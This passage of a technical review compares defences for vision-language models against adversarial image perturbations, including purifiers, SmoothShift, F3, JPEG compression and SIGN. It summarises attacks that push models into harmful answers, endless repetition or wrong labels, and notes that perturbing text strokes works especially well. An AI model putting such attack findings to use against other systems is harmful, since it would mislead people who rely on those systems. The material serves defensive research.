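| TextVQA, Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.7 | 4.0 |
| TextVQA, new questions, Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.5 | 5.9 |
| Shop pages, Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.5 | 3.0 |
| Shop pages, new pages, Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.3 | 1.0 |
| TextVQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.8 | about 26.5 |
| Shop pages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5 | 2.5 |

Much of this comes from the loss of resolution. A shop page has 518,400 pixels and the shrunken copy has 65,536, about an eighth as many. A product photograph becomes roughly 47 pixels wide and 83 high, which is often still enough to recognise the product. Small text suffers more. In a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, a letter 12 pixels across shrinks to 3, and the purifier then covers those 3 pixels with noise and fills in a likely replacement. Both versions add and remove noise, so the comparison doesn't separate the harm of shrinking from that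 of purifying.

The figure of 4.0 makes the tiled version look somewhat better than it is. DC is random, so every run gives a slightly different picture. Lin and colleagues took the most common answer over 20 purified copies for the tiled version and over 8 for the shrunken one. A single tiled copy loses 10.8 points on average, and shrinking still loses about 25 points more than that. How the tiles overlap matters less, as other arrangements lose between 3.1 and 7.5 points.

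Running DC at full resolution only partly fixes the problem for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Tiles recover 32 of the 59 points that the model loses on TextVQA, but it still scores far lower than with no purifier. Tiling can't be the cause of the remaining loss, because two other purifiers that also ran at full size lowered the same model's score by only 2.1 and 0.1 points. DC's heavier noise probably makes text illegible to this model.

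Shrinking the image lowers accuracy much less on attacked pages than on clean ones. On attacked shop pages, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 79.2% of the time when the defence shrank the image and 87.5% when it used tiles. A test that counted only attacked pages would miss most of the difference between the two versions. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier case of the same problem with reading text, in which DiffPure, another purifier from the classifier literature, cut LLaVA-1.5's score on clean TextVQA images from 37.1 to 20.9.

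### The damage falls on the part that decides the answer

A defence can remove a little detail from the whole image without harming classification if the evidence for the label is spread across the image. Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent's evidence is spread out in this way by looking for the region of the image that decides its answer.

When only the requested product's photograph was blanked out on the shop pages, the undefended agent chose correctly 21.0% of the time, about the same as guessing among five cards. It still chose correctly 93.5% of the time when another product's photograph was blanked out instead. So it recognised the requested product rather than finding it by elimination.

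Attackers can exploit the same concentration. With a budget of 8/255, Lin and colleagues altered only the strokes of the text in TextVQA photographs and made the model answer wrongly in 64% of 50 cases. Altering an equally large area without text succeeded in 5% of 21 cases. The text attack ran for more optimisation steps, which exaggerates the gap. With the same number of steps, it succeeded in 50% of its cases, and its success rate was 38 percentage points higher on the 21 images that both attacks covered.

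The loss of accuracy on clean images also comes mainly from purifying the product photographs and the tiles that contain text. Purifying only the product photographs reduced accuracy 1.05 times as much as purifying the whole page, a difference within error. Purifying everything except the photographs reduced it by 0.8 points. On TextVQA, purifying only the tiles that contain text reduced accuracy 1.13 times as much as purifying all the tiles, and purifying only the other tiles caused no measurable loss.

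A defender gains very little by leaving the background unpurified. To preserve accuracy on clean images, the purifier would have to leave the product photograph or the text unchanged, but the attacker puts the perturbation there.

The shop result depends partly on the page design. The cards carry no product names, so the agent had to rely on the photograph. On a real shop page it could also read the title, so a damaged photograph might matter less. The TextVQA result doesn't have this weakness, because the answer to a question about words in a picture can usually be found in only one place.

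### An ordinary denoiser on ordinary photographs

In a milder test of this misfit, Zhang and colleagues measured how DnLUT, a fast denoiser from conventional image processing, affects the performance of six VLMs on clean images. The 200 test images were split equally among four collections: general objects, places, pet breeds and faces. They ran the same test on AMIA, a defence designed for VLMs that masks three patches, or about 19% of the image. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, with the score on its worst collection in brackets.

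| Model | No defence | DnLUT | AMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 97.0 (88) | 95.5 (82) | 95.5 (82) |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 98.5 (94) | 97.5 (90) | 97.5 (90) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.5 (78) | 93.0 (78) | 93.0 (78) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.0 (72) | 91.5 (70) | 91.5 (70) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 94.5 (80) | 94.0 (80) | 94.0 (76) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.5 (94) | 95.0 (82) | 96.0 (84) |

DnLUT lowers the average score by 0.5 to 2.5 points, where half a point is one image out of 200. The most striking drop is on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose score on one collection fell from 94 to 82, a loss of at least 6 of the 50 images. Across all four collections the model lost only 5 images on balance, so it must have gained slightly on at least one other. A small average loss can therefore hide a large loss on one collection, though with 50 images per collection, chance may account for part of the drop.

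The table is weak support for the claim about alignment. AMIA was made for VLMs, yet its average loss equals DnLUT's on five of the six models. The test also limited DnLUT to 0.5% of the pixels, to match SIGN. A denoiser normally processes the whole image, so DnLUT might do more damage in normal use. None of the four datasets includes a text-reading task, the kind on which DC did the most harm.

### Some older methods still win

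Defences designed for VLMs often do no better than older methods, which suggests that the older methods' main weakness is not that they ignore language. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on three VLMs, two older techniques, frequency compression and a form of smoothing called total variation minimisation, kept higher scores under attack than the newer DPS, F3 and ET3. Frequency compression did remove fine detail, however. On clean images, it lowered LLaVA-1.5's score by 12.9 points on TextVQA but only 1.8 on the general questions of VQAv2.

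Lin and colleagues found a wider gap between two purifiers: DC, the classifier method, and DiffCAP, which Fu, Wu and colleagues designed for VLMs. On attacked shop pages, the agent chose correctly 87.5% of the time with DC and 30.0% with DiffCAP, which was hardly better than no defence. The attack budget of 64/255 may be more than DiffCAP can reasonably handle, but DC also led on TextVQA at 8/255, by 87.6% to 60.6%. However, DiffCAP did not measurably reduce performance on clean TextVQA images.

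In the same experiments, Lin and colleagues tested whether a purifier works better when it uses information from the VLM. They had computed DC's attention mask from the VLM's encoder. Removing the mask lowered accuracy on attacked pages from 87.5% to 84.2%, a difference within statistical error. They also saw almost no effect when they repeated the test on new pages. DiffCAP normally uses CLIP vectors to decide how much noise to add. When Lin and colleagues used the VLM's encoder instead, accuracy was 35.0%, compared with 28.3% to 30.0% for the CLIP versions, and the error ranges overlapped widely.

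Purifiers designed for VLMs can keep habits from classifier research. DiffPure-VLM, for example, also shrinks its input to 256 by 256 pixels.

### How much of the misfit is about alignment?

Resolution and fine detail are the better-supported explanation, because Lin and colleagues changed only how the image reached the purifier and most of the performance drop on clean images disappeared. The shop task also supports this explanation. The agent there picks one of five digits, which is close to classification, and a classifier's purifier at full resolution lowers its score by 3 points or less. The drop is larger when the model has to read text.

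Some evidence suggests that alignment also matters. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) sorted the numbers in CLIP's vectors by whether images or texts activate them more strongly. They then injected harmful phrases into harmless-looking pictures and adjusted each picture so that one group of numbers matched those of a benign picture. Before the adjustment, the attacks succeeded 73.3% of the time on LLaVA-1.5. Matching the numbers that respond mostly to images lowered this to 62.7%, matching those that respond mostly to text lowered it to 24.9%, and matching a random selection lowered it to 54.3%.

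Some parts of an image's vector influence the language model far more than others, and a denoiser that uses only pixels cannot identify them. But Yan and colleagues used pictures that were harmful because of the words in them, so the text-related parts of the vector understandably mattered most. A perturbation that only spoils a caption may work through other parts.

Another hint comes from the two Qwen models, which were given the same photographs through the same purifier at full resolution. One lost 4 points on TextVQA and the other about 26.5. The purified images differed slightly because each model supplied its own attention mask, but lost pixels can hardly explain a gap of that size. Perhaps the older model's encoder handles slightly smudged letters poorly. Or the encoder may still represent the letters, but in vectors the language model can no longer use, which would be a failure of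 alignment. Training a small text reader directly on the encoder's output would help distinguish these explanations. If it could read the purified letters while the full model could not, the fault would lie in the connection to the language model.

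## How far do smoothing, shifting and compressing the image get?

The simplest input-side defences use no second neural network. They round the pixel values, compress the image, blur it slightly or shift it by a few pixels before it reaches the model. They work at any resolution, so they avoid the shrinking that caused most of the damage in Lin and colleagues' tests. Against attackers who don't know about the defence, the best of them restores most of a VLM's score. Shifting the image contributes more to this recovery than smoothing it.

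### What each operation removes

Guo, Rana and colleagues tested five image operations as defences for image classifiers in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017): bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, total variation minimisation, cropping with rescaling, and quilting. Researchers now test several of these as simple defences for VLMs.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. Guo and colleagues kept 3 bits, which leaves eight levels about 36 apart on the 0 to 255 scale. In a flat area whose values lie between two rounding boundaries, a perturbation of 4 disappears. In a textured area, the same perturbation moves roughly one value in nine over a boundary, and each of those values jumps by 36. The average change is still 4, so a model that adds up many pixels is affected about as much as before. This may be why bit-depth reduction does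 badly in the tests below.

JPEG compression cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, rounding the finer patterns more coarsely because people hardly notice them. This often rounds a faint, fine-grained perturbation to zero, but it can also remove the edges of small print.

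Total variation minimisation looks for a new image $z$ that stays close to the received image $x$ but has smaller differences between neighbouring pixels. In its basic form, it solves

$$\min_z \; \|z - x\|^2 + \lambda\, TV(z),$$

where $TV(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbours and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the smoothing. As *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) puts it, total variation measures fine-scale variation. A speckle of plus and minus 4 creates a difference of up to 8 between neighbours all over the picture, while an object's outline creates large differences only along a line. The minimisation therefore removes the speckle and mostly keeps the outline. It has to solve this problem anew for every image, which makes it slower than rounding or compression, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

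Cropping and rescaling moves the perturbation but doesn't remove it from the part of the image that remains. Guo and colleagues averaged the classifier's predictions over random crops, which is easy with a fixed list of labels but not with free text. Quilting changes the image most, rebuilding it from small pieces of clean pictures in a database. It lowers a classifier's accuracy on clean images and would preserve details such as a phone number poorly.

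In tests by Guo and colleagues, total variation minimisation and quilting protected classifiers best, especially classifiers trained on transformed images. A plug-and-play defence for a VLM has to work without that training.

Later defences randomly combine several weak operations. Researchers still use one of these defences, BaRT ("barrage of random transforms"), for comparison. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) lists the operations in such an ensemble, including JPEG compression, swirls, added noise, zooming, and changes of contrast and colour.

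### How SmoothShift works

SmoothShift smooths the image and then moves it. For each image, it randomly selects one of three smoothing filters, one of three movements, and the settings for both. Chen and colleagues chose filters that average neighbouring pixels but are designed to preserve edges.

The bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weight of neighbour $j$ for pixel $i$ is

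$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{distance}^2}{2\sigma_{\text{space}}^2} - \frac{\text{colour difference}^2}{2\sigma_{\text{colour}}^2}\right).$$

Suppose the colour scale $\sigma_{\text{colour}}$ is 0.1, with colours running from 0 to 1. A neighbour that differs by 8/255 in all three colour values keeps 86% of the weight it would have with an identical colour, so the filter averages the perturbation away. A white neighbour of a black pixel gets almost no weight, so the edge of a letter stays sharp.

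The guided filter keeps a fraction $a = v/(v+\varepsilon_g)$ of each pixel's deviation from the local average, where $v$ is the local variance and $\varepsilon_g$ sets the filter's strength. It then averages these fractions over the neighbourhood. With $\varepsilon_g = 0.001$, a speckle of plus and minus 4/255 on a plain wall gives $a = 0.2$, so the filter removes about four fifths of it. Across the edge of a black letter on white paper, $a$ is above 0.99. The filter therefore preserves the letter, but also any perturbation on its edge, and Lin and colleagues found that strokes of text are an effective place to attack.

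The third filter, local similarity averaging, takes the unweighted mean of the neighbours whose values are within a fixed threshold of the centre pixel's value.

The movement is a shift, a rotation or a change of scale. The shift is cyclic, so pixels that leave one side of the image come back in on the other. It changes no pixel values, whereas rotation and scaling have to interpolate between pixels and can leave black borders. A shift also moves every pixel by the same amount, while a rotation moves pixels further the farther they are from the centre. Turning a 336-pixel image by two degrees moves a pixel at the middle of the right edge by about 6 pixels, but one 20 pixels from the centre by less than 1.

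### Why three pixels help and fourteen don't

Chen and colleagues got the idea of moving the image from an experiment with cyclic shifts. In their example, LLaVA-1.5 gave a wrong answer to a question about an attacked picture. It answered correctly after the picture was shifted by 3 pixels, but wrongly again after a shift of 14 pixels, which is the width of one patch in its vision encoder.

They then varied the shift on TextVQA for LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B. Most shifts weakened the attack substantially, but accuracy on attacked images dropped sharply again at shifts of one and two patch widths. Accuracy on clean images changed comparatively little across all shifts.

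The first step of the vision encoder explains most of this. For each patch, the encoder multiplies the list of 588 colour values $x_p$ by a fixed matrix $W$ and adds a vector that marks the patch's position. Multiplication by a matrix is linear, so the perturbation $d_p$ in that patch contributes its own separate term:

$$W(x_p + d_p) = W x_p + W d_p.$$

The perturbation changes an output number with weights $w_1$ to $w_{588}$ by the sum of $w_j d_j$. This change is largest when each $d_j$ has the same sign as $w_j$, as with the linear score described earlier.

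A shift of 14 pixels moves the entire contents of each patch into the next grid cell. Every $d_j$ is still multiplied by the weight that the attacker chose it for, so $W d_p$ is unchanged. The only differences are the position vector and, for patches in a strip at the edge, the neighbours.

After a shift of 3 pixels, each $d_j$ is multiplied by the weight for a position three columns away, and 3 of the patch's 14 columns come from the neighbouring patch. The signs no longer match, so the terms partly cancel. If all weights had the same size and the new signs were unrelated to the old ones, the sum would typically shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{588}$, or about 24. The real reduction is probably smaller, because neighbouring weights in a trained encoder tend to be similar. PGD optimises the perturbation for the whole network, not just this first step, but every later step depends on the first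 step's output.

The encoder still recognises what is in the photograph after the shift because it learned from millions of pictures with objects at every possible offset from the grid. The shift disrupts the perturbation, which was made to work at only one offset.

A defence that shifts the image before the model resizes it must account for the resizing, because the protection depends on the size of the shift afterwards. If LLaVA shrinks a photograph from 1,008 pixels wide to 336, a 42-pixel shift in the original becomes exactly 14 pixels, and most of the protection is lost.

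### SmoothShift against its rivals

Chen and colleagues compared SmoothShift with other defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using APGD attacks computed on the undefended model. The table shows average scores across two captioning sets, COCO and Flickr30k, and two question-answering sets, TextVQA and VQAv2. The last two columns use larger perturbation budgets than most defence papers test.

| Defence | Clean | 4/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
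|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.65 | 16.15 | 6.30 | 4.62 |
| SmoothShift | 78.97 | 70.08 | 57.03 | 42.75 |
| AOM | 78.82 | 61.47 | 11.32 | 4.82 |
| Frequency compression | 76.02 | 60.68 | 49.13 | 39.56 |
| Total variation minimisation | 79.80 | 55.84 | 30.70 | 5.65 |
| F3 | 66.55 | 46.71 | 31.90 | 16.50 |
| BaRT | 78.89 | 39.70 | 19.33 | 9.49 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 80.54 | 28.38 | 9.00 | 4.61 |
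| DPS | 73.26 | 16.17 | 7.20 | 5.17 |

AOM, F3 and DPS are recent defences for vision-language models. F3 adds noise to the image, and DPS queries the model on cropped copies, then gives it those answers. The averages mix CIDEr scores, which can exceed 100, with percentages, so they are better for ranking the defences than for measuring how much they differ.

At 4/255, SmoothShift keeps most of the clean score, and it lowers the score on clean images by less than 2 points. Its lead over frequency compression shrinks from 9.4 points at 4/255 to 3.2 at 32/255, where the two are practically equal on VQAv2. AOM is second at 4/255 but nearly useless at 16/255. Total variation minimisation also fails at the largest budget, perhaps because it can no longer separate a strong perturbation from real detail. A ranking at one small budget is therefore a poor guide to how the defences perform against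 an attacker who can tolerate more visible changes.

The results carry over to newer models. The next table gives accuracy on clean images and, after the slash, on images attacked at 4/255.

| Model and defence | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, none | 71.10 / 4.36 | 80.44 / 14.58 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, SmoothShift | 66.88 / 56.16 | 79.07 / 73.56 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, total variation | 68.38 / 50.34 | 79.11 / 64.44 |
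| Qwen3.5-4B, frequency compression | 54.91 / 45.04 | 78.30 / 69.90 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, none | 76.47 / 18.28 | 75.82 / 34.14 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, SmoothShift | 74.89 / 67.20 | 74.82 / 71.72 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, total variation | 75.73 / 52.88 | 74.96 / 65.32 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, frequency compression | 69.25 / 46.96 | 73.63 / 63.02 |

Tasks that require reading text suffer most, as with the purifiers in Lin and colleagues' tests. SmoothShift lowers Qwen3.5's clean score by 4.2 points on TextVQA and 1.4 on VQAv2, and LLaVA-1.5's by 2.8 and 0.7. It also recovers less of the accuracy lost to the attack on TextVQA, where Qwen3.5 gets back to only 79% of its undefended clean score, compared with 91% on VQAv2. When Chen and colleagues gradually strengthened the smoothing, clean COCO captions hardly changed, but TextVQA accuracy fell noticeably. Shrinking the image too far also lowered TextVQA accuracy.

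An ablation by Chen and colleagues, which removed one half of the method at a time, suggests that smoothing is the half the method can more easily do without. At 4/255 on LLaVA-1.5, movement alone averages 65.5 over the four datasets, more than any rival defence in the table. Smoothing alone averages 46.3, less than total variation minimisation. Adding smoothing to movement raises the average by 4.6 points under attack and lowers it by 0.6 on clean images. On TextVQA, it adds 2.0 points under attack and loses 1.0 on clean images, so a user whose documents rarely come under attack might do better to leave smoothing out.

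Chen and colleagues ran all the rival defences themselves, using each method's recommended settings and the same attacked images. Those choices are fair, but they also examined how SmoothShift's settings affect its scores on COCO and TextVQA, two of the four test sets. If they chose the final settings from those results, SmoothShift had an advantage that its rivals lacked. The main comparison also omits JPEG compression and random resizing with padding. The second omission matters more, because random resizing with padding is an older way to move pixels off the patch grid and takes equally little computation.

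SmoothShift also produced the best captions under seven further attacks, including VEAttack and Verbose Images. But caption quality is the wrong measure for Verbose Images, which aims to lengthen answers, because a caption can start well and still run on without stopping. In all these tests the attacker did not take the defence into account. An attacker who optimises through SmoothShift recovers part of the attack's lost effect.

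### F3 adds noise to counter noise

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, start from the attention that the first word of the answer pays to each visual token. They found that an attack changes this attention, and that adding random noise to the attacked image brings it slightly closer to what the clean image would produce. F3 uses the noisy copy as a guide:

1. Add random noise of up to $\alpha$ to the received image $x'$.
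2. Run the model on both versions and record the attention.
3. Compute the gradient $g$, which tells how a change in each pixel of $x'$ would alter the distance between the two attention patterns.
4. Move every pixel by up to $\beta$ in the direction that reduces this distance.

The best-performing version, F3-v3, sets the size of each move by

$$x^{p} = x' - \beta \cdot \min\left(\frac{g_{\text{norm}}}{\text{mean}(g_{\text{norm}})},\, 1\right) \cdot \text{sign}(g),$$

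where $g_{\text{norm}}$ is the gradient rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The intention is that pixels with larger gradients move further. As printed, however, the formula rescales the signed gradient, so the most negative value becomes 0 and that pixel doesn't move at all. A pixel with almost no gradient lands near the middle of the range and moves by nearly the full $\beta$. With the usual $\beta$ of 32/255, the purified image looks noisier than the attacked one.

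On 1,000 VQAv2 questions, an attack lowered InstructBLIP's score from 75.95 to 24.88. Adding random noise of up to 32/255 raised the score only to 31.34, while F3-v3 raised it to 54.74, so the direction of the noise matters.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation for why it matters is less certain. An earlier version, F3-v2, chooses the size of each move at random and scored 46.15. It did no better, at 45.89, when they replaced the noisy guide with the attention for the true clean image, which a defender never has. A guide with noise of only 2/255 worked almost as well, at 44.59, although its attention was no closer to the clean pattern than the attacked image's was. Perhaps almost any step along the attention gradient disrupts the attack, and the guide needn't resemble the clean image much.

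Chen and colleagues' figures for F3 are close to those in the F3 paper, which makes it less likely that they put competing defences at a disadvantage. Both groups attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B at 16/255 and scored it on VQAv2 questions, though with different samples and slightly different attacks.

| | No defence | F3 |
|---|---|---|
| F3 paper | 17.19 | 54.92 |
| Chen and colleagues | 17.30 | 50.34 |

The drop in score on clean images is also similar. F3 lowered InstructBLIP's score from 75.95 to 63.26 in Zhang and colleagues' test, and LLaVA's from 76.40 to 68.24 in Chen and colleagues'. A weaker $\beta$ of 8/255 lowered InstructBLIP's score by 7.9 points instead of 12.7, but its score under attack then reached only 35.99.

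The two papers disagree about how well F3 handles images containing text. Zhang and colleagues argue that F3 suits charts and documents better than a diffusion purifier because it doesn't depend on a network trained on one kind of picture, but they tested it on general questions, object photographs and captions. On TextVQA, Chen and colleagues found that F3 cut LLaVA's clean score from 48.61 to 31.58 and Qwen3.5's from 71.10 to 36.94. F3 adds noise of up to 32/255, which makes documents hard to read.

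Zhang and colleagues also compared F3 with older defences, using an attack at 8/255 that took each defence into account. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 33.02 with JPEG, 43.08 with random resizing and padding, and 60.23 with F3. Random resizing and padding beat JPEG, which fits the finding that moving the image helps more than cleaning it. F3's score is harder to interpret because the attack ran for only 20 steps and may have been too weak for such a complicated defence.

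### Tests by researchers who build attacks

People who propose a defence want it to look strong, but people who propose an attack usually want to show that it survives defences, so their tests have the opposite bias.

In the Grounding-Driven Attack paper, Zhang and colleagues tested four defences on eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They computed the perturbations on a single CLIP encoder and counted an attack as successful if a judge model rejected the caption. The reported average success rate was 43.25% without a defence, 41.95% with bit-depth reduction, 30.80% with NRP (a purification network), 29.39% with JPEG and 25.83% with the diffusion purifier DiffPure. The individual rates in the same table average 42.0% without a defence and 28.9% with JPEG, but the order stays the same.

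DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, owes its lead over JPEG almost entirely to OpenFlamingo, where the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time without a defence, 74.4% with JPEG and 54.0% with DiffPure. Across the other seven models, the average attack success rate was 22.4% with JPEG and 21.8% with DiffPure. JPEG did slightly better than DiffPure on GPT-4o and Gemini.

JPEG compression worked far better against CrossMPI, the attack that makes a model answer the attacker's question. Yang and colleagues computed perturbations on one version of MiniGPT-4 and tested them on that model and four others. The table shows the attack success rates averaged over the five models.

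| Defence | COCO | ImageNet | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 90.3% | 73.9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 16.5% | 29.7% | 26.0% |
| Random rotation, up to 15 degrees | 17.5% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 9.4% | 18.1% | 17.8% |
| SmoothVLM | 0.6% | 1.7% | 6.4% |
| DPS | 29.4% | 39.0% | 25.2% |

SmoothVLM blacks out a random fifth of the pixels in each of five copies and takes a majority vote over the answers.

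Resizing and rotation both stop most of the attacks, although Yang and colleagues describe the protection as limited. They work even though CrossMPI's optimisation already includes a rotated and a rescaled copy of the image. The optimisation includes no JPEG copy, which may be why JPEG compression works better than resizing or rotation here, while resizing works better than JPEG in the F3 paper. An attacker could easily add a JPEG copy to the optimisation.

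As with transfer between models, the attacker's goal probably matters, because a damaged perturbation can still cause some wrong caption but less often produces the one answer that CrossMPI requires.

Neither paper reports how the defended models handled clean images, or how often they answered attacked ones correctly. Without those figures, a defence against the captioning attack can look worse than it is, because the judge may reject a caption that the model would have got wrong even without the attack. A defence against CrossMPI can look better than it is, because a model that can't make out a picture with a fifth of its pixels missing won't mention the sheep that the attacker wanted it to report.

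## Can a defence change only a few pixels or patches?

Smoothing, compressing or shifting an image alters nearly every pixel. SIGN, a defence from May 2026, replaces one pixel in 200 and leaves the others, including the perturbation in them, unchanged. It still stopped most of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried. Other recent defences black out a few patches or delete a few visual tokens inside the model. If changes this small are enough, a defence can preserve almost all of the detail a VLM needs. But it isn't clear why they work, so it's hard to predict whether they would stop other attacks.

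### How SIGN chooses and replaces pixels

SIGN relies on a map of the vision encoder that Zhang and colleagues call the structural prior. They compute it once per model, before any attacked image arrives, by running $B$ ordinary, unlabelled images through the encoder's $L$ layers. For each patch position $i$, they average the length of the encoder's vectors:

$$s_i = \frac{\text{sum of } |v_{i,\ell,m}| \text{ over all layers } \ell \text{ and images } m}{B \times L}$$

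Here $v_{i,\ell,m}$ is the vector that layer $\ell$ produces for patch $i$ of image $m$, and the bars denote its length. Averaging over varied images should cancel most of what is specific to any one image and leave the encoder's typical response at each position. The default prior uses 200 ImageNet images. For LLaVA-1.5, the prior is a 24 by 24 grid of scores. For models that accept any resolution, the grid matches the smallest input they support.

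When a user submits an image, SIGN stretches this grid to the image's size. Each pixel $u$ gets a score $P(u)$, which is an average of the four nearest patch scores, with closer patches given more weight. Neighbouring pixels therefore have almost the same $P$, and the map of $P$ is the same for every image of a given size.

A second score, $A(u)$, depends on the picture. For each colour, SIGN finds the median value in a small square window around the pixel and measures how far the pixel is from it. $A(u)$ is the average of the three distances. The total score is

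$$q(u) = \lambda P(u) + (1-\lambda)A(u),$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the prior. The published equations leave out how to bring $P$ and $A$ to a common scale, although $\lambda$ means little without one.

SIGN then goes through the pixels from the highest score to the lowest. It selects a pixel only if the window around it contains fewer than a fixed number of already selected pixels, and it stops once it has selected 0.5% of the image's pixels. It then replaces each selected pixel with the mean of the unselected pixels in its window.

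Take a window of 3 by 3 grey pixels, whose three colour values are equal:

$$\begin{pmatrix}100&102&101\\99&109&100\\101&100&103\end{pmatrix}$$

The median is 101, so the middle pixel, at 109, deviates by 8. If the largest deviation anywhere in the image is 40 and is scaled to 1, the middle pixel's anomaly score is 8/40 = 0.2. With a prior of 0.6 and $\lambda = 0.5$, its total score is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The surrounding pixels have nearly the same prior, so if their deviations are smaller, SIGN reaches the middle pixel first. With a limit of one pixel per window, it skips the other eight. It replaces the middle pixel's value with their mean, 806/8 or about 101. If the attacker had raised the middle pixel from 101, SIGN has undone the attack there but not at the other eight pixels.

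SIGN changes 0.5% of the pixels, or 564 of the 112,896 in a 336 by 336 image. LLaVA-1.5 divides the image into 576 patches, so this averages about one changed pixel per patch. But the limit of one selected pixel per 3 by 3 window allows up to 49 in a single patch, so a dozen patches could hold them all.

Real detail can also get a high anomaly score. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel in a flat area can deviate from the median by at most 16. A black line one pixel wide on white paper deviates by 255, because the line fills only three of the nine pixels in the window and the median is white. Many of the pixels that SIGN replaces may therefore belong to fine lines and specks rather than to the perturbation. Losing this detail hardly matters in a photograph of a dog, but it could matter in a scanned table.

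### Protection and clean scores

Zhang and colleagues tested SIGN on two sizes each of InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. They computed perturbations with four attack methods (Visual-Adv, Con Instruction, RECITE and CroPA++) for three goals: a harmful answer, endless repetition and a fixed wrong label. None of the attacks accounted for SIGN. Some methods could not be adapted to every goal, and the results cover only the combinations that produced working attacks.

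The test used the same 200 images as the earlier comparison of DnLUT and AMIA, none of which had been used to build the prior. GPT-5.5 was the main judge of whether answers were harmful, and the researchers checked all results by hand.

SIGN's average defence success rate was above 87%, and it was the best or nearly the best defence for most models. On clean images, four of the six models kept their undefended score with SIGN, and the other two lost one image out of 200. Under DnLUT and AMIA, models lost one to five images each. SIGN also hardly changed the encoder's vectors for clean images, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99. It takes about 0.16 seconds per image.

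These figures support the claim that SIGN does little harm to ordinary photographs, but they don't cover documents, where its preference for thin lines might matter. The defence success rate is also defined generously, because GPT-5.5 was instructed to count nonsensical or garbled text as a successful defence against a jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues saw no such output with SIGN, but they don't report how often a defended model answered correctly about an attacked image.

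The ablations used RECITE, the strongest of the four attack methods. Protection rose most as the share of replaced pixels grew from 0.1% to 0.5%. Replacing about 0.9% of pixels, or about 1,000 in a LLaVA-1.5 image, raised protection above 95% on nearly all models. A very small window weakened the defence, especially on LLaVA.

The prior can be built from a few images. The success rate in this test was 30% with no defence, 86% with a prior from 200 ImageNet pictures, and 84% with a prior from 10. Priors from pictures of pets and of places also gave 84%, and one from faces gave 86%. In a test of this size, differences of 2 points could be due to chance.

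### Why would 564 pixels be enough?

SIGN should do almost nothing, according to a simple linear estimate. The encoder's first step adds up 588 products to get each output number for a patch, and undoing the perturbation at one pixel corrects only three of them. If the perturbation affects all 588 products equally, the attack keeps 99.5% of its effect on that patch, as if its budget had fallen from 8/255 to 7.96/255. A reduction that small can't explain the protection, since Chen and colleagues found that even a budget of 2/255 cut LLaVA-1.5's average score from 80.65 to 25.40.

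However, replacing a pixel can do more than remove the perturbation there. If the pixel belonged to a thin line and changes by 100 levels in all three colours, the patch moves by a Euclidean distance of $100\sqrt{3}$, or about 173. An attack that changes each of the patch's 588 colour values by 8 levels moves it by $8\sqrt{588}$, or about 194. SIGN may therefore change some patches nearly as much as the attack does, but in an unrelated direction. The encoder evidently tolerates such changes on clean images, but on attacked images they might disrupt a perturbation that depends on an exact combination of values.

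Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the protection to the prior, which they say marks the places where the encoder is most sensitive, so that a few replacements there suppress much of the attack. Some of their results do show that the choice of pixels matters. The defence was clearly weaker on several models when it used the anomaly score without the prior, and $\lambda$ = 0.3 and 0.5 gave the best averages. Median filtering, restricted to the same 0.5% of pixels, also protected much less.

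But the prior measures the length of the encoder's vectors, not how much they change when the pixels change. A long vector may even be harder to disturb. CLIP's encoder rescales each vector to a standard size at the start of a layer's computations, so a shift of a given size changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's.

The exact shape of the prior doesn't seem to matter much either. The prior from faces resembled the default one least, with a cosine similarity of 0.908, yet it protected equally well. A similarity of 0.908 is weaker evidence of a stable pattern than it seems, because all the scores are positive, and two unrelated patterns of positive numbers that vary by about a third around their average have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The heat maps for LLaVA-1.5-7B are better evidence, since Zhang and colleagues found high scores in similar places whichever images they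 used.

Another ablation replaced the weighted sum of the two scores with their product. The table gives defence success rates against RECITE with the sum, then with the product.

| Model | Harmful answer | Endless repetition | Fixed wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-13B | 90% / 28% | 98% / 100% | 100% / 94% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94% / 64% | 100% / 94% | 100% / 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% / 78% | 94% / 100% | 100% / 94% |

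The two rules for choosing pixels protected almost equally well against attacks that cause endless repetition or wrong labels, but their protection differed greatly against attacks that cause harmful answers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that any small change breaks any attack.

The worse performance of the product of the prior and the anomaly score doesn't favour the sensitive-places account either. The product is high only where both scores are high, so it restricts the replacements to regions with a high prior. If those regions were where the attack is most vulnerable, the product should do well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it does worse because the prior is low over much of the image, which suppresses the anomaly score there. They also found that allowing more replacements in the same window often weakened the defence. Both results suggest that spreading the replacements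 over the image helps, perhaps more than finding special places does.

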